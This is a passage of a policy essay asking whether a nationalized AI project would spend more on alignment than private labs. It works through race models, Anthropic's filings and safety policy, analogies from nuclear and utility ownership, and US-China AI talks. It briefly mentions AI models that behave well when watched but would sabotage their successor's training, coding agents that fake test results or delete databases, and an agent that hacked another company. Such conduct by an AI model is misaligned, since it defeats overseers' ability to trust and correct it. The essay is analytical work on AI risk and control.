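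Jones's starting point holds despite this objection. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. Avoiding the same risk is worth only $10 billion to a company that could lose $1 trillion. How much a country should spend also depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk, and the assumption that it takes a year's GDP to remove half of the removable risk is very pessimistic. If $100 billion were enough, then under the simple formula with Jones's other values, a state that counts every American life should spend about $690 billion in total, or roughly 0.2% of GDP a year for ten years, while the company should spend nothing.

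This calculation shows how little of the public's interest in avoiding extinction appears in a company's accounts. It estimates what a country has reason to spend, so it doesn't predict what a government would do.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Real companies don't always behave like the one in the formula. Anthropic is a hard test for the claim that commercial pressure leads companies to cut back on safety, because its founders set it up to resist that pressure. On October 26, 2026, it filed to sell shares to the public, so it had to explain to investors how it would balance safety against growth.

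Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the prospectus tries to present a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. It mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. In his view, it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason not to dwell on profits it might give up. Playing down its sacrifices is still a little surprising, because describing them could win investors' trust, and Amodei did describe them when defending the company's record in public.

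According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to do the research that produces better AI. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. So the company is telling investors that its survival depends on the capabilities loop that Carlsmith hopes alignment research can outpace. Anthropic may well use many of its automated researchers for alignment. But the warning to investors is about falling behind in capabilities, so an executive who moved half of those researchers to alignment would have to explain why this didn't make losing to rivals more likely.

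Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July version of its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The company reaches it if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The policy warns that every other danger on its list could then develop very quickly. It recommends that a developer at that point be able to make a strong argument that nobody has trained its models, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals. Under the policy, then, alignment should be in good order by the same milestone that the prospectus describes as a condition of staying in business.

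The policy originally committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. That promise would have helped here, but Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

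Anthropic explains this reason more fully in the policy itself. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore lists what it will do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to the second list alone, but promises to follow it when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Mowshowitz found the same division in the prospectus. Anthropic would carry out only one part of its "Pacing the Frontier" plan alone, which is to embed outside evaluators, and the rest would have to apply across the industry.

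One can read this as a company giving in to competition, or as an honest admission that the old promise was never very firm. An Anthropic insider who defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that the policy had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. Both readings fit the argument about costs. Anthropic would lose sales, staff and influence if it paused, while most of the benefit would go to people who own no shares in it, and part of that benefit would disappear if rivals kept going.

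A government could stop every developer in its territory at once, so no domestic company would lose customers to another by slowing down. Nationalization would do this, but so would a law, which Anthropic prefers in its policy. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement the policy's recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

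### What loosens the pressure

Defenders of private development reasonably reply that customers pay for reliable models. A company that buys a coding agent doesn't want it to delete a database, fake its test results or email confidential files to strangers. Much of the work that prevents this is alignment research by the definition used here, and a lab can charge for the result. On this view, the example of the $1 trillion company in the formula is too pessimistic, because it treats alignment only as insurance and ignores the revenue it brings in.

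Commercial pressure works best on failures that customers can see. Users will notice a model that cheats on one task in fifty, and some will switch to a competitor. But if a model behaves well in every ordinary task and would still sabotage the training of its successor, customers have nothing to complain about until it is too late. They won't pay extra for a model that behaves well when nobody is checking, because they can't tell whether they have one. A profit-seeking lab might therefore do plenty of alignment research and still neglect the part that matters most in the window.

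Some of the money spent on catching small lies would also help with catching big ones, since the same methods may work for both. But using those methods may also make a model better at hiding its lies. If customers reward a lab for models that look honest, the lab has to be careful not to train only for the appearance of honesty.

The second reply is that ordinary investors don't always control a lab. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters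 and no right to profits. An ordinary investor who wants the company to cut its alignment budget can't outvote the founders.

This weakens the pressure from shareholders, but it doesn't require anyone to spend more on alignment, and founders with secure control can also use that control to go faster. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The public-benefit duty is loose enough that directors could defend spending either 2% or 20% on alignment as a reasonable balance.

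The structure also can't protect Anthropic from financial pressure. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. The commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. This doesn't make the company insolvent, because the payments will be spread over years and it expects to keep growing, but it does depend on that growth. Founders who care only about safety would still need to sell a great deal of AI, or persuade investors that they soon will, to keep the chips that both kinds of research run on.

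A state could buy the same chips as a private lab with tax money, which is probably its clearest advantage. It could use half of them for alignment for a year and still pay its suppliers, though it would have to justify the expense to somebody else.

### Elections and yearly budgets

Governments consist of politicians who face elections and officials who have to ask for money. The argument so far has simplified this by treating the state as a single patient person who worries about the whole population. But an American president's term lasts four years and a House member's lasts two, and both know that someone else will have to deal with a disaster that happens after they leave.

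The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of short terms. Suppose a disaster is equally likely in each of the next twenty years and a president counts only the four years of one term. The president then counts a fifth of the real risk, or 2% instead of 10%. With a loss of $100 trillion and $k = 1$, the best spending falls from $9.2 billion to $7.6 billion, still well above the company's $4.6 billion. Short terms alone don't remove the state's advantage. The advantage would disappear if the president were sure that the danger lay beyond the next election, because the counted risk and the spending would then be zero. If the window opens within a year or two, as some developers expect, a president will find it hard to justify spending nothing on those grounds.

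A more serious problem is that voters can't see the disasters a policy prevents. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on natural disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. It estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. Alignment spending is also preparation, and its benefits are especially hard to see. If no catastrophe happened, voters would struggle to tell whether the president had doubled alignment spending or had cut it and been lucky.

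Governments' existing budgets fit this pattern. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any special concern for the distant future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. If they are right, states with hundreds of trillions of dollars at stake are spending less than the formula recommends. The larger loss is real, but the people who write the budget bear only part of it.

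People can make large sacrifices quickly once a danger is obvious. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Much of this loss came from people deciding to stay at home, and hardly anybody thinks the response was well planned, but people made the sacrifice within weeks. A state might do the same after a frightening AI accident, but alignment research would ideally be done before the accident.

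Yearly budgets could also slow a state project down. Congress has to approve most federal research spending each year, and when it misses the deadline it usually extends the previous year's budget, which generally stops agencies from starting new programmes. A state project that discovered a serious flaw in October might have to wait months for money to hire a new team, while a private lab could hire one that week.

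This matters less for AI research labor. Once the government has paid for a data center, its managers can move chips from capabilities to alignment without asking Congress, just as a company can. Private budgets aren't especially stable either. OpenAI's four-year pledge to its Superalignment team lasted less than a year. An annual appropriation would last longer than that, particularly if the law names the programme and somebody in Congress cares about it.

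### What happens when private owners run the plant

Since no government has yet built a frontier model, the best evidence on ownership comes from older industries. The most useful theory comes from *The Proper Scope of Government* (Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1997), which asks when a state should run a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor. It starts from the fact that a contract can't describe everything. A government can specify how many prisoners a private prison must hold, but it can't easily specify how well the guards should judge when a fight is about to break out.

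In their model, the person running the service can put effort into finding improvements and into cutting costs in ways that lower quality without breaking the contract. A private contractor cuts too much because it keeps all the savings and doesn't bear the loss in quality. A government manager has less reason to cut, because he needs permission and keeps little of the saving. But the contractor also invents more, because it can bargain with the government for about half of an improvement's value. A government manager gets less, because the government already owns the service and could use much of the idea without its inventor.

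An example with invented numbers shows both effects. If skipping a check would save a lab $10 million but do $30 million of harm that no contract covers, the contractor would skip it and the government manager wouldn't. A new testing method might be worth $20 million and take $6 million of effort to develop. The contractor would develop it if he could expect $10 million for it, but a government manager who could expect only a quarter of its value, $5 million, would not.

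Alignment has both features that matter in this theory. It is too hard to measure to be written into a contract, so a contractor could cut it without anyone being able to prove a breach. This favours a state laboratory. Alignment also needs inventions, because present methods aren't good enough for much stronger models, and this favours private labs. But the rewards in the theory don't have to be money. A government researcher who cares about preventing a catastrophe, or about the respect of other scientists, may work on a better method without getting a share of its value. If many of the labs' researchers are like that, a state lab would lose less inventiveness than the theory predicts.

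American nuclear power gives some evidence on whether stronger profit incentives make a dangerous plant less safe. From the late 1990s, about half of the country's commercial reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold and those that weren't, so that industry-wide improvements wouldn't be credited to the sales.

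Safety appeared to improve at the plants that changed owners. In a summary of the work, Hausman (2014) reported fewer unplanned changes in power, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The plants also produced more electricity, by about 10 percentage points according to earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram. Hausman argues that the owner of a reactor in a competitive market earns a lot for every hour it runs, so an accident that shuts it down is expensive. The old utilities could recover their costs through regulated prices, so they had less to lose from an outage.

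These results are weaker than they first look. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the methods and data. They found much smaller and less significant effects, and no significant effect at all when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) answered their criticisms in *Comment*, but a result that depends on two years of data deserves little weight. The evidence still counts against the simple prediction that competition made reactors more dangerous.

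The sellers were regulated companies owned by investors, as Karney explains in *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019), and the buyers were private too. "Public utility" describes what such a company does, not who owns it. The sales therefore test what happens when private owners face stronger commercial pressure, which is the half of the question that concerns the labs, but they don't compare private business with the state.

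The nuclear case depends on two conditions that AI companies don't fully meet. A reactor with a small fault stops earning money, but a company can often keep selling a model after a small alignment failure. Hausman stresses that the mechanism also needs a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, because limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. No American regulator can yet shut down a frontier model as routinely. Hausman also couldn't measure the risk of a meltdown directly and had to assume that it rose and fell with smaller incidents, which would be an even less safe assumption for AI.

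France's experience with nuclear power suggests that a single national project could learn faster than rival labs. French reactors were once more reliable than American ones. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites an earlier study that attributed this to standard designs and a single national monopoly, which made it easy to pass lessons from one plant to another. A merged AI project could likewise share alignment findings that rival labs now keep from each other. But between 2009 and 2018, American plants were available 92% of the time and French plants only 73%. Availability isn't a measure of safety, and France may have had other reasons to run its reactors less, so this is only weak evidence that a monopoly's early advantage can disappear.

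### What happens when the owner is a government

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) directly compares public and private facilities that do similar work under the same American environmental laws. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for factors including the facility's size, its state, its past violations and the poverty of the surrounding area.

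Public facilities broke the rules more often on every measure.

| Type of violation | Excess at public facilities, relative to the average |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 9% |
| Serious breach of the Clean Air Act | 20% |
| Drinking water: health standards | 14% |
| Drinking water: testing and reporting | 29% |

The gaps in air violations are only about one percentage point, because violations are uncommon. When Konisky and Teodoro included all facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. The clearest gap was in testing and reporting water quality, where managers have the most control and the quality of the local river has the least effect.

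Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that broke air pollution rules than a private one. Public water utilities seemed slightly less likely than private ones to face formal action, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro's explanation bears on the idea that a state takes a bigger loss into account than a company does. A city may have good reason to want clean water, but the manager of its water utility has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes before buying new equipment. A private utility can more easily pass the cost on to customers. If the public utility breaks the rules, a fine takes money from the same people the rules protect, and nobody can put the utility out of business. Public agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost several court and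 administrative battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then got an exemption from Congress.

Unlike a town waterworks, a national AI project wouldn't have to raise customers' bills to pay for safety, and a government willing to spend trillions on chips could afford to fund alignment properly. Most of the public facilities in the study were also local, and breaking an environmental rule isn't the same as spending too little on safety research. But incentives inside the state would still be a problem, because the whole nation would bear the $100 trillion loss, while the project's director would be under pressure from a deadline, a budget and a minister or president who wants results.

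Nationalization might also weaken outside pressure. Today a lab has to take seriously a government's threat of a fine, a lost contract or a ban. If the government owned the lab, the agency that checked its alignment would be criticizing another part of the same government, and could hardly threaten to bankrupt the lab. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal wrote in 1977, in a passage that Konisky and Teodoro quote: "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." To benefit from its larger stake in safety, a state would have to give somebody outside the project the power to stop it.

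## Rivals at home and abroad

A government can stop every AI developer in its own territory, but not those in other countries. If the United States merged OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other American labs into one project, they would no longer have to worry about losing to each other, but they would still have to worry about losing to China. A government might worry about that much more than a company does. Both changes affect how much time and computing power the project could spare for alignment.

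### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, $c$, and chooses a safety level, $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. The losing teams' safety levels don't affect these probabilities, because those teams never finish building their AI.

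A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1-e$ if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where $e$ is the team's enmity toward the other team. If $e$ is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which gives it an expected payoff of about $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1-e)$. So it has no reason to overtake as long as

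$$s - \Delta \le s(1-e), \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

$$s^* = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

Armstrong and colleagues give the same answer without the algebra. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. They assume all teams feel the same enmity, but only the rival's matters in this derivation, because the rival is deciding whether to cut corners on safety to overtake the leader. For an American project, the relevant enmity is how much Beijing would hate to see it win.

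The safety level covers more than the alignment share, since a team can also be careful by testing for longer or releasing later. But alignment research takes chips and people away from capabilities work, so a race also puts pressure on teams to do less of it.

### Replacing company rivals with a state

Suppose the leading company is 0.1 ahead of the next one and enmity between them is only 0.2. The leader's safety level is then 0.5. The rival could win by dropping its own safety to just under 0.4, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.4. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety.

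If the government then merges the companies, pooling their chips doubles the lead to 0.2, but the nearest rival is now a hostile state with an enmity of 0.8. The safety level falls to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75% despite the larger lead.

| Lead | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

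In this comparison, nationalization raises safety only if the lead grows by a larger factor than enmity. Enmity has quadrupled, so the project would need a lead of more than 0.4 to be safer than the companies were. If the leading company's advantage had been as large as enmity, that company would have been completely safe, and a merger couldn't have made it safer.

Having fewer competitors lowers the risk in the model. Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and all the teams will know each other's capabilities when they choose their precautions, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for five teams with an enmity of 0.5. With two teams, the chance falls to 42%. But if the merger also doubles enmity to 1, the chance rises back to 67%, which cancels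 almost all the benefit of going from five teams to two.

"Racing to the Precipice" recommends encouraging groups to merge and lists joint projects as a way to reduce enmity. This advice fits a joint American and Chinese project better than an American one, because a merger of American labs would still leave the United States and China, the two rivals with the most enmity, competing with each other.

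### China was already in the race

The example is unfair to nationalization, because it compares companies racing without China to a government racing against China. In reality the American labs already have a Chinese competitor. The model needs a small extension to cover this, in which the leader has to be careful not to tempt either its domestic rival, $d$, or its foreign one, $f$:

$$s^* = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta_d}{e_d}, \frac{\Delta_f}{e_f}\right)$$

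Suppose that before the merger China is 0.15 behind the leading American company and feels an enmity of 0.6 toward it. Competition with the domestic rival would allow the company a safety level of 0.5, but competition with China limits it to 0.25. After the merger, the lead over China is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, so nationalization leaves the safety level at 0.25.

If a merger left China's hostility and the American lead over China unchanged, it couldn't lower safety, because it would only remove a competitor. Anyone who thinks nationalization would make the race more dangerous therefore has to show that it would make China more hostile or shrink the American lead.

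It is hard to say how much more hostile China would become. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that American talk of using superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task) already gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. One of their examples comes from the chief executive of a private company, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A project that answered to the Pentagon, with its interest in weapons, would presumably alarm Beijing further. But China's enmity toward the American labs must already be above 0.2, so the first example's jump from 0.2 to 0.8 is probably too large.

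The model also leaves out the possibility that nobody builds the AI. This matters if both sides are afraid of losing control of it. Suppose even a team that takes every precaution has only a 50% chance of success. The rival's payoffs from overtaking the leader and from letting it win are then both halved, so the rival makes the same choice as before and the race is just as fast. Shared fear slows the race only if the competitors can also agree to stop, which the model doesn't allow.

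### Spending the lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues for a government project in which the United States would pool its resources, lock down its secrets, and use part of its lead over China to get alignment right while AI is speeding up AI research. His argument depends on that lead being large enough for the country to give some of it up. A company a month ahead of its nearest competitor has almost no lead to give up.

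A lead could make time for a lot of alignment research. If the imaginary state project, with 300 units of research effort per year, stopped capabilities work for six months and moved everyone and everything to alignment, it could do 150 units of alignment research. The private labs in the same example do 25 units a year, so they would need six years to do as much. Some of the extra effort would surely be wasted, since people and models trained for capabilities work wouldn't all be equally good at alignment, but even a third of the 150 units would equal two years of the labs' work.

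So the argument depends on whether a merger would lengthen the lead and whether the government would then use it for alignment work. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined both questions in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note about merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). They found it unclear how a merger would affect racing between the United States and China.

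Pooling all the computing power would speed up the American side, and this could reduce racing later, because a project that is further ahead has more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own labs. Suppose the leading American company is 12 months from a system that can take over AI research and China is 18 months away, a lead of six months. Pooling chips cuts the American time to eight months. The lead then grows to ten months if China carries on as before, but shrinks to four if China merges its labs and cuts its own time to 12 months.

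The American project might also gain less speed than one would expect from its chips. According to Forethought, it would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies, and it might have fewer new ideas because fewer teams would be trying different things. China could try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from. China would also find the models harder to steal, but would want them more.

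Even with a larger lead, the government might not pause. If it set up the project to beat China, stopping halfway would look like giving up. In 2024 a congressional commission on China, which Katzke and Futerman quote, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. An official running that programme would struggle to justify using half the chips to look for flaws in a model that already worked.

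Forethought's best guess was that centralization would probably intensify racing with China, mainly because China would speed up, and wouldn't much reduce the risk of AI taking over. Forethought was very uncertain about all of this. It allowed that China might lack the chips to keep up, or that the Americans might merge their labs surprisingly efficiently, in which case the American lead would grow and racing would fall. Its main objection to a single project was that it would concentrate too much power. That could be reason enough to reject nationalization, but it has no bearing on how much a national project would spend on alignment.

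Katzke and Futerman raise a more fundamental objection to Aschenbrenner. For the sake of argument, they accept his claim that superintelligence would give whoever has it a "decisive military advantage", which would have to be strong enough to overcome a nuclear deterrent. But if China believes that too, it has reason to attack or sabotage an American project before it is done. Katzke and Futerman see three reasons China might not interfere. It might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States wouldn't need to race. It might not know how far the project had got, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or it might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no lead to use for alignment work.

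Espionage creates a similar problem. China could erase the project's lead by stealing its research, and would have more reason to use force if it couldn't. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) likewise concludes that a race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into a war.

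A war game is weak evidence about what Beijing would do, and bombing American data centers would risk a nuclear war that China presumably doesn't want. Cyberattacks and bribing employees seem more likely. These would shorten the American lead without ending the project, which would hurt Aschenbrenner's plan but not make it impossible. The plan looks best if the United States can get perhaps a year ahead without China catching up or panicking, but nobody has shown how to do that.

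Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race gives states an incentive to move resources from research on controlling AI to research on making it stronger. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, because slow progress would give other states time to catch up. But rapid progress also leaves less time to develop new alignment methods and makes existing ones more likely to stop working. So a government would have the most reason to build superintelligence first when it most needs alignment research and has the least time for it.

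### Competition over safety

Although rivalry between labs can hurt alignment, Forethought lists three ways it can help. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their competitors, and make safer products when customers want them and can tell the difference.

A merger would remove most of this competition. An Anthropic researcher who exposes a dangerous flaw in an OpenAI model embarrasses a competitor, but in a merged project the same researcher would be embarrassing their own boss. The Future of Life Institute now compares American labs by grading them on safety. Outsiders would have no other American lab to compare the merged project with, so they might not notice if it did worse than an independent Anthropic would have done.

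It is unclear how much alignment research this competition produces. A lab that wants a good reputation has reason to fund research it can publish, but it may get little credit for checking whether an unreleased model would sabotage its successor. Competition can also make companies collectively less careful. Anthropic, for example, cited its competitors when explaining why it had dropped its promise to pause. Regulation could limit this race without a merger, as Forethought points out, though it admits that good regulation is difficult in such a young field.

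Two teams inside a single project might still compete to train the next model, each hoping to get the chips and the credit. They would feel much less enmity than companies do, but they might also be very close in capability. In the race model, a team that is 0.02 ahead of a colleague's team, with an enmity of 0.05, chooses a safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 that the competing companies chose.

Unlike rival companies, both teams in a national project have the same director, who can order them to meet the same safety standard or assign each to find flaws in the other's model. The project could keep some of the useful rivalry this way, but only if the director wanted to. OpenAI's teams also shared a leadership, and its choices were the problem when the alignment team competed with the rest of the company for chips.

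### Whether states can agree to slow down

Some people argue that nationalization would improve safety even without a large lead, because a government might be able to end a race and companies can't. If a lab discovers that its models are dangerously misaligned, it can stop its own work, but its competitors will carry on, so its main option is to ask the government for help. In a national project, the government would see the evidence for itself. The project's leaders would have access to the president, the military and Congress, and could ask them to slow AI development across the country and negotiate with China.

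Whether negotiation could work depends partly on how much each side values winning. In the race model, both sides would benefit from an agreement to take every precaution. The national project would win with a safety level of 1 instead of 0.25, so its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 1 and China's from 0.05 to 0.2. But China would be tempted to cheat. If the Americans took every precaution, China could overtake them at a safety level just under 0.8 and expect a payoff of almost 0.8 instead of 0.2. A company in the same position would expect almost 0.9 if it cheated and 0.8 if it kept its word. States would therefore gain proportionally more than companies from an agreement, but would also be much more tempted to break it.

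Katzke and Futerman think this is the wrong account of why a state would race. A race to superintelligence could start a war, and the winner could be left with a system nobody controls or, if control works, a small group powerful enough to overthrow its own government. A state that understood this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other side to. That makes the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

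In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let $p$ be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth $10p$ and racing is worth $2p + (1-p)$, so a state should hold back if

$$10p \ge 2p + (1-p), \quad \text{which means} \quad p \ge \frac{1}{9}$$

On these numbers, an 11% chance that the other side will keep its word is enough, so inspections could be far from perfect. But this result comes mostly from setting the value of racing alone at 2. If that value were 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident. If it were more than 10, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

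So a government that is confident in its alignment research, or thinks an American victory would be wonderful, has more reason to race than one that fears its own AI systems. However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The 2026 talks between the United States and China are the best available test of whether governments see it that way. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that a round in Beijing in May ended without either side signing anything. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs.

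The United States and China did agree to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout.

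By November the agenda had grown slightly. Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue came "without a commitment to slow AI development". In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), which implies that he puts a high value on racing alone.

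At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just beforehand. Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work.

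Companies couldn't have done these things. OpenAI can't set up a crisis line to Beijing, and such a line could prevent a war by letting one government warn the other that an accident isn't an attack. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* valued the September summit mainly for creating working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. But neither government has promised to build anything more slowly, whereas OpenAI said in August that it would, after one of its agents hacked another company. Governments have shown that they can talk about the race, which is necessary for ending it, but they are still a long way from ending it.

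The United States also held these talks without owning any of the leading labs. It could negotiate a slowdown and impose it on private companies by law. Ownership might make this quicker, because officials could stop the work without waiting for Congress or fighting the companies in court. But it might also make officials less willing to agree to a slowdown, since they would be giving up their own project.

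Some kinds of cooperation, such as sharing information about progress, could make the race more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1 have a 67% chance of disaster if they know each other's capabilities, but only 50% if neither knows its own or its rival's. A team that learns its rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. This suggests that governments should be more willing to share methods for testing AI systems than the results. But they can't check an agreement to slow down without learning something about each other's progress, and the paper warns that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

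Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centers, which satellites can see. Governments could add outside auditors, whistleblower protections and controls built into the chips. They concede that verification would get harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips, and that inspections can expose military secrets. To reduce that risk, they suggest keeping the chips that train the strongest models separate from the ones that run military AI.

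This works better for agreements not to build something than for agreements to spend more on alignment. An inspector can count the chips in a data center but can't easily tell whether the models running on them are looking for flaws in a system or designing its successor. Two governments that agreed to devote 30% of their computing power to alignment would have to let foreign inspectors see what their best researchers were working on. A national project that trained weapons systems in the same buildings would be much less likely to let inspectors in than a private lab that did no weapons work.

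## Weapons goals and the focus on an adversary

Weapons work would also change what a national project's managers funded. An army judges a programme mainly by what it gives soldiers to use. A missile still in testing can't be used in this year's war, and a general who delays it for improvements has to assume that the enemy isn't waiting. Alignment researchers working for that general would have to show that they were helping to get models deployed, or at least not delaying them.

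Suppose a model is ready, but its developers want another month to look for flaws. They think the month would cut the chance of a serious failure from 5% to 4%, and that a failure would do $1 trillion of damage, so the month is worth $10 billion. A company that would lose $2 billion in sales should wait. A defence official might think that each month without the model adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of losing a war, and that losing would cost $20 trillion. The official would then value the delay at a loss of $20 billion, which exceeds the $10 billion benefit, and would deploy the model now.

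If the same official thought a failure could do $100 trillion of damage, the month would be worth $1 trillion and the official would easily choose to wait. So a military purpose harms alignment most when officials take defeat very seriously but think of a model's misbehavior as an ordinary defect, like a rifle jamming.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

American defence officials gave their view of this tradeoff in a six-page memo on January 9, 2026. The memo, from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, sets out a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force, and most of the numbers in it are deadlines.

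| What the memo requires | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Justify any refusal to share data with the department's AI office | 7 days |
| Deploy the newest commercial models | 30 days after public release |
| Write benchmarks for "model objectivity" | 90 days |
| Show the seven flagship projects working for users | 6 months |
| Put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts | 180 days |

The flagship projects must report monthly on "deployment velocity" and on how quickly they complete an operational cycle. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps the mission. An alignment team that delayed a release by two months to fix a flaw would lower the project's speed scores, and would get credit for the fix only if soldiers then used the model more or got more out of it.

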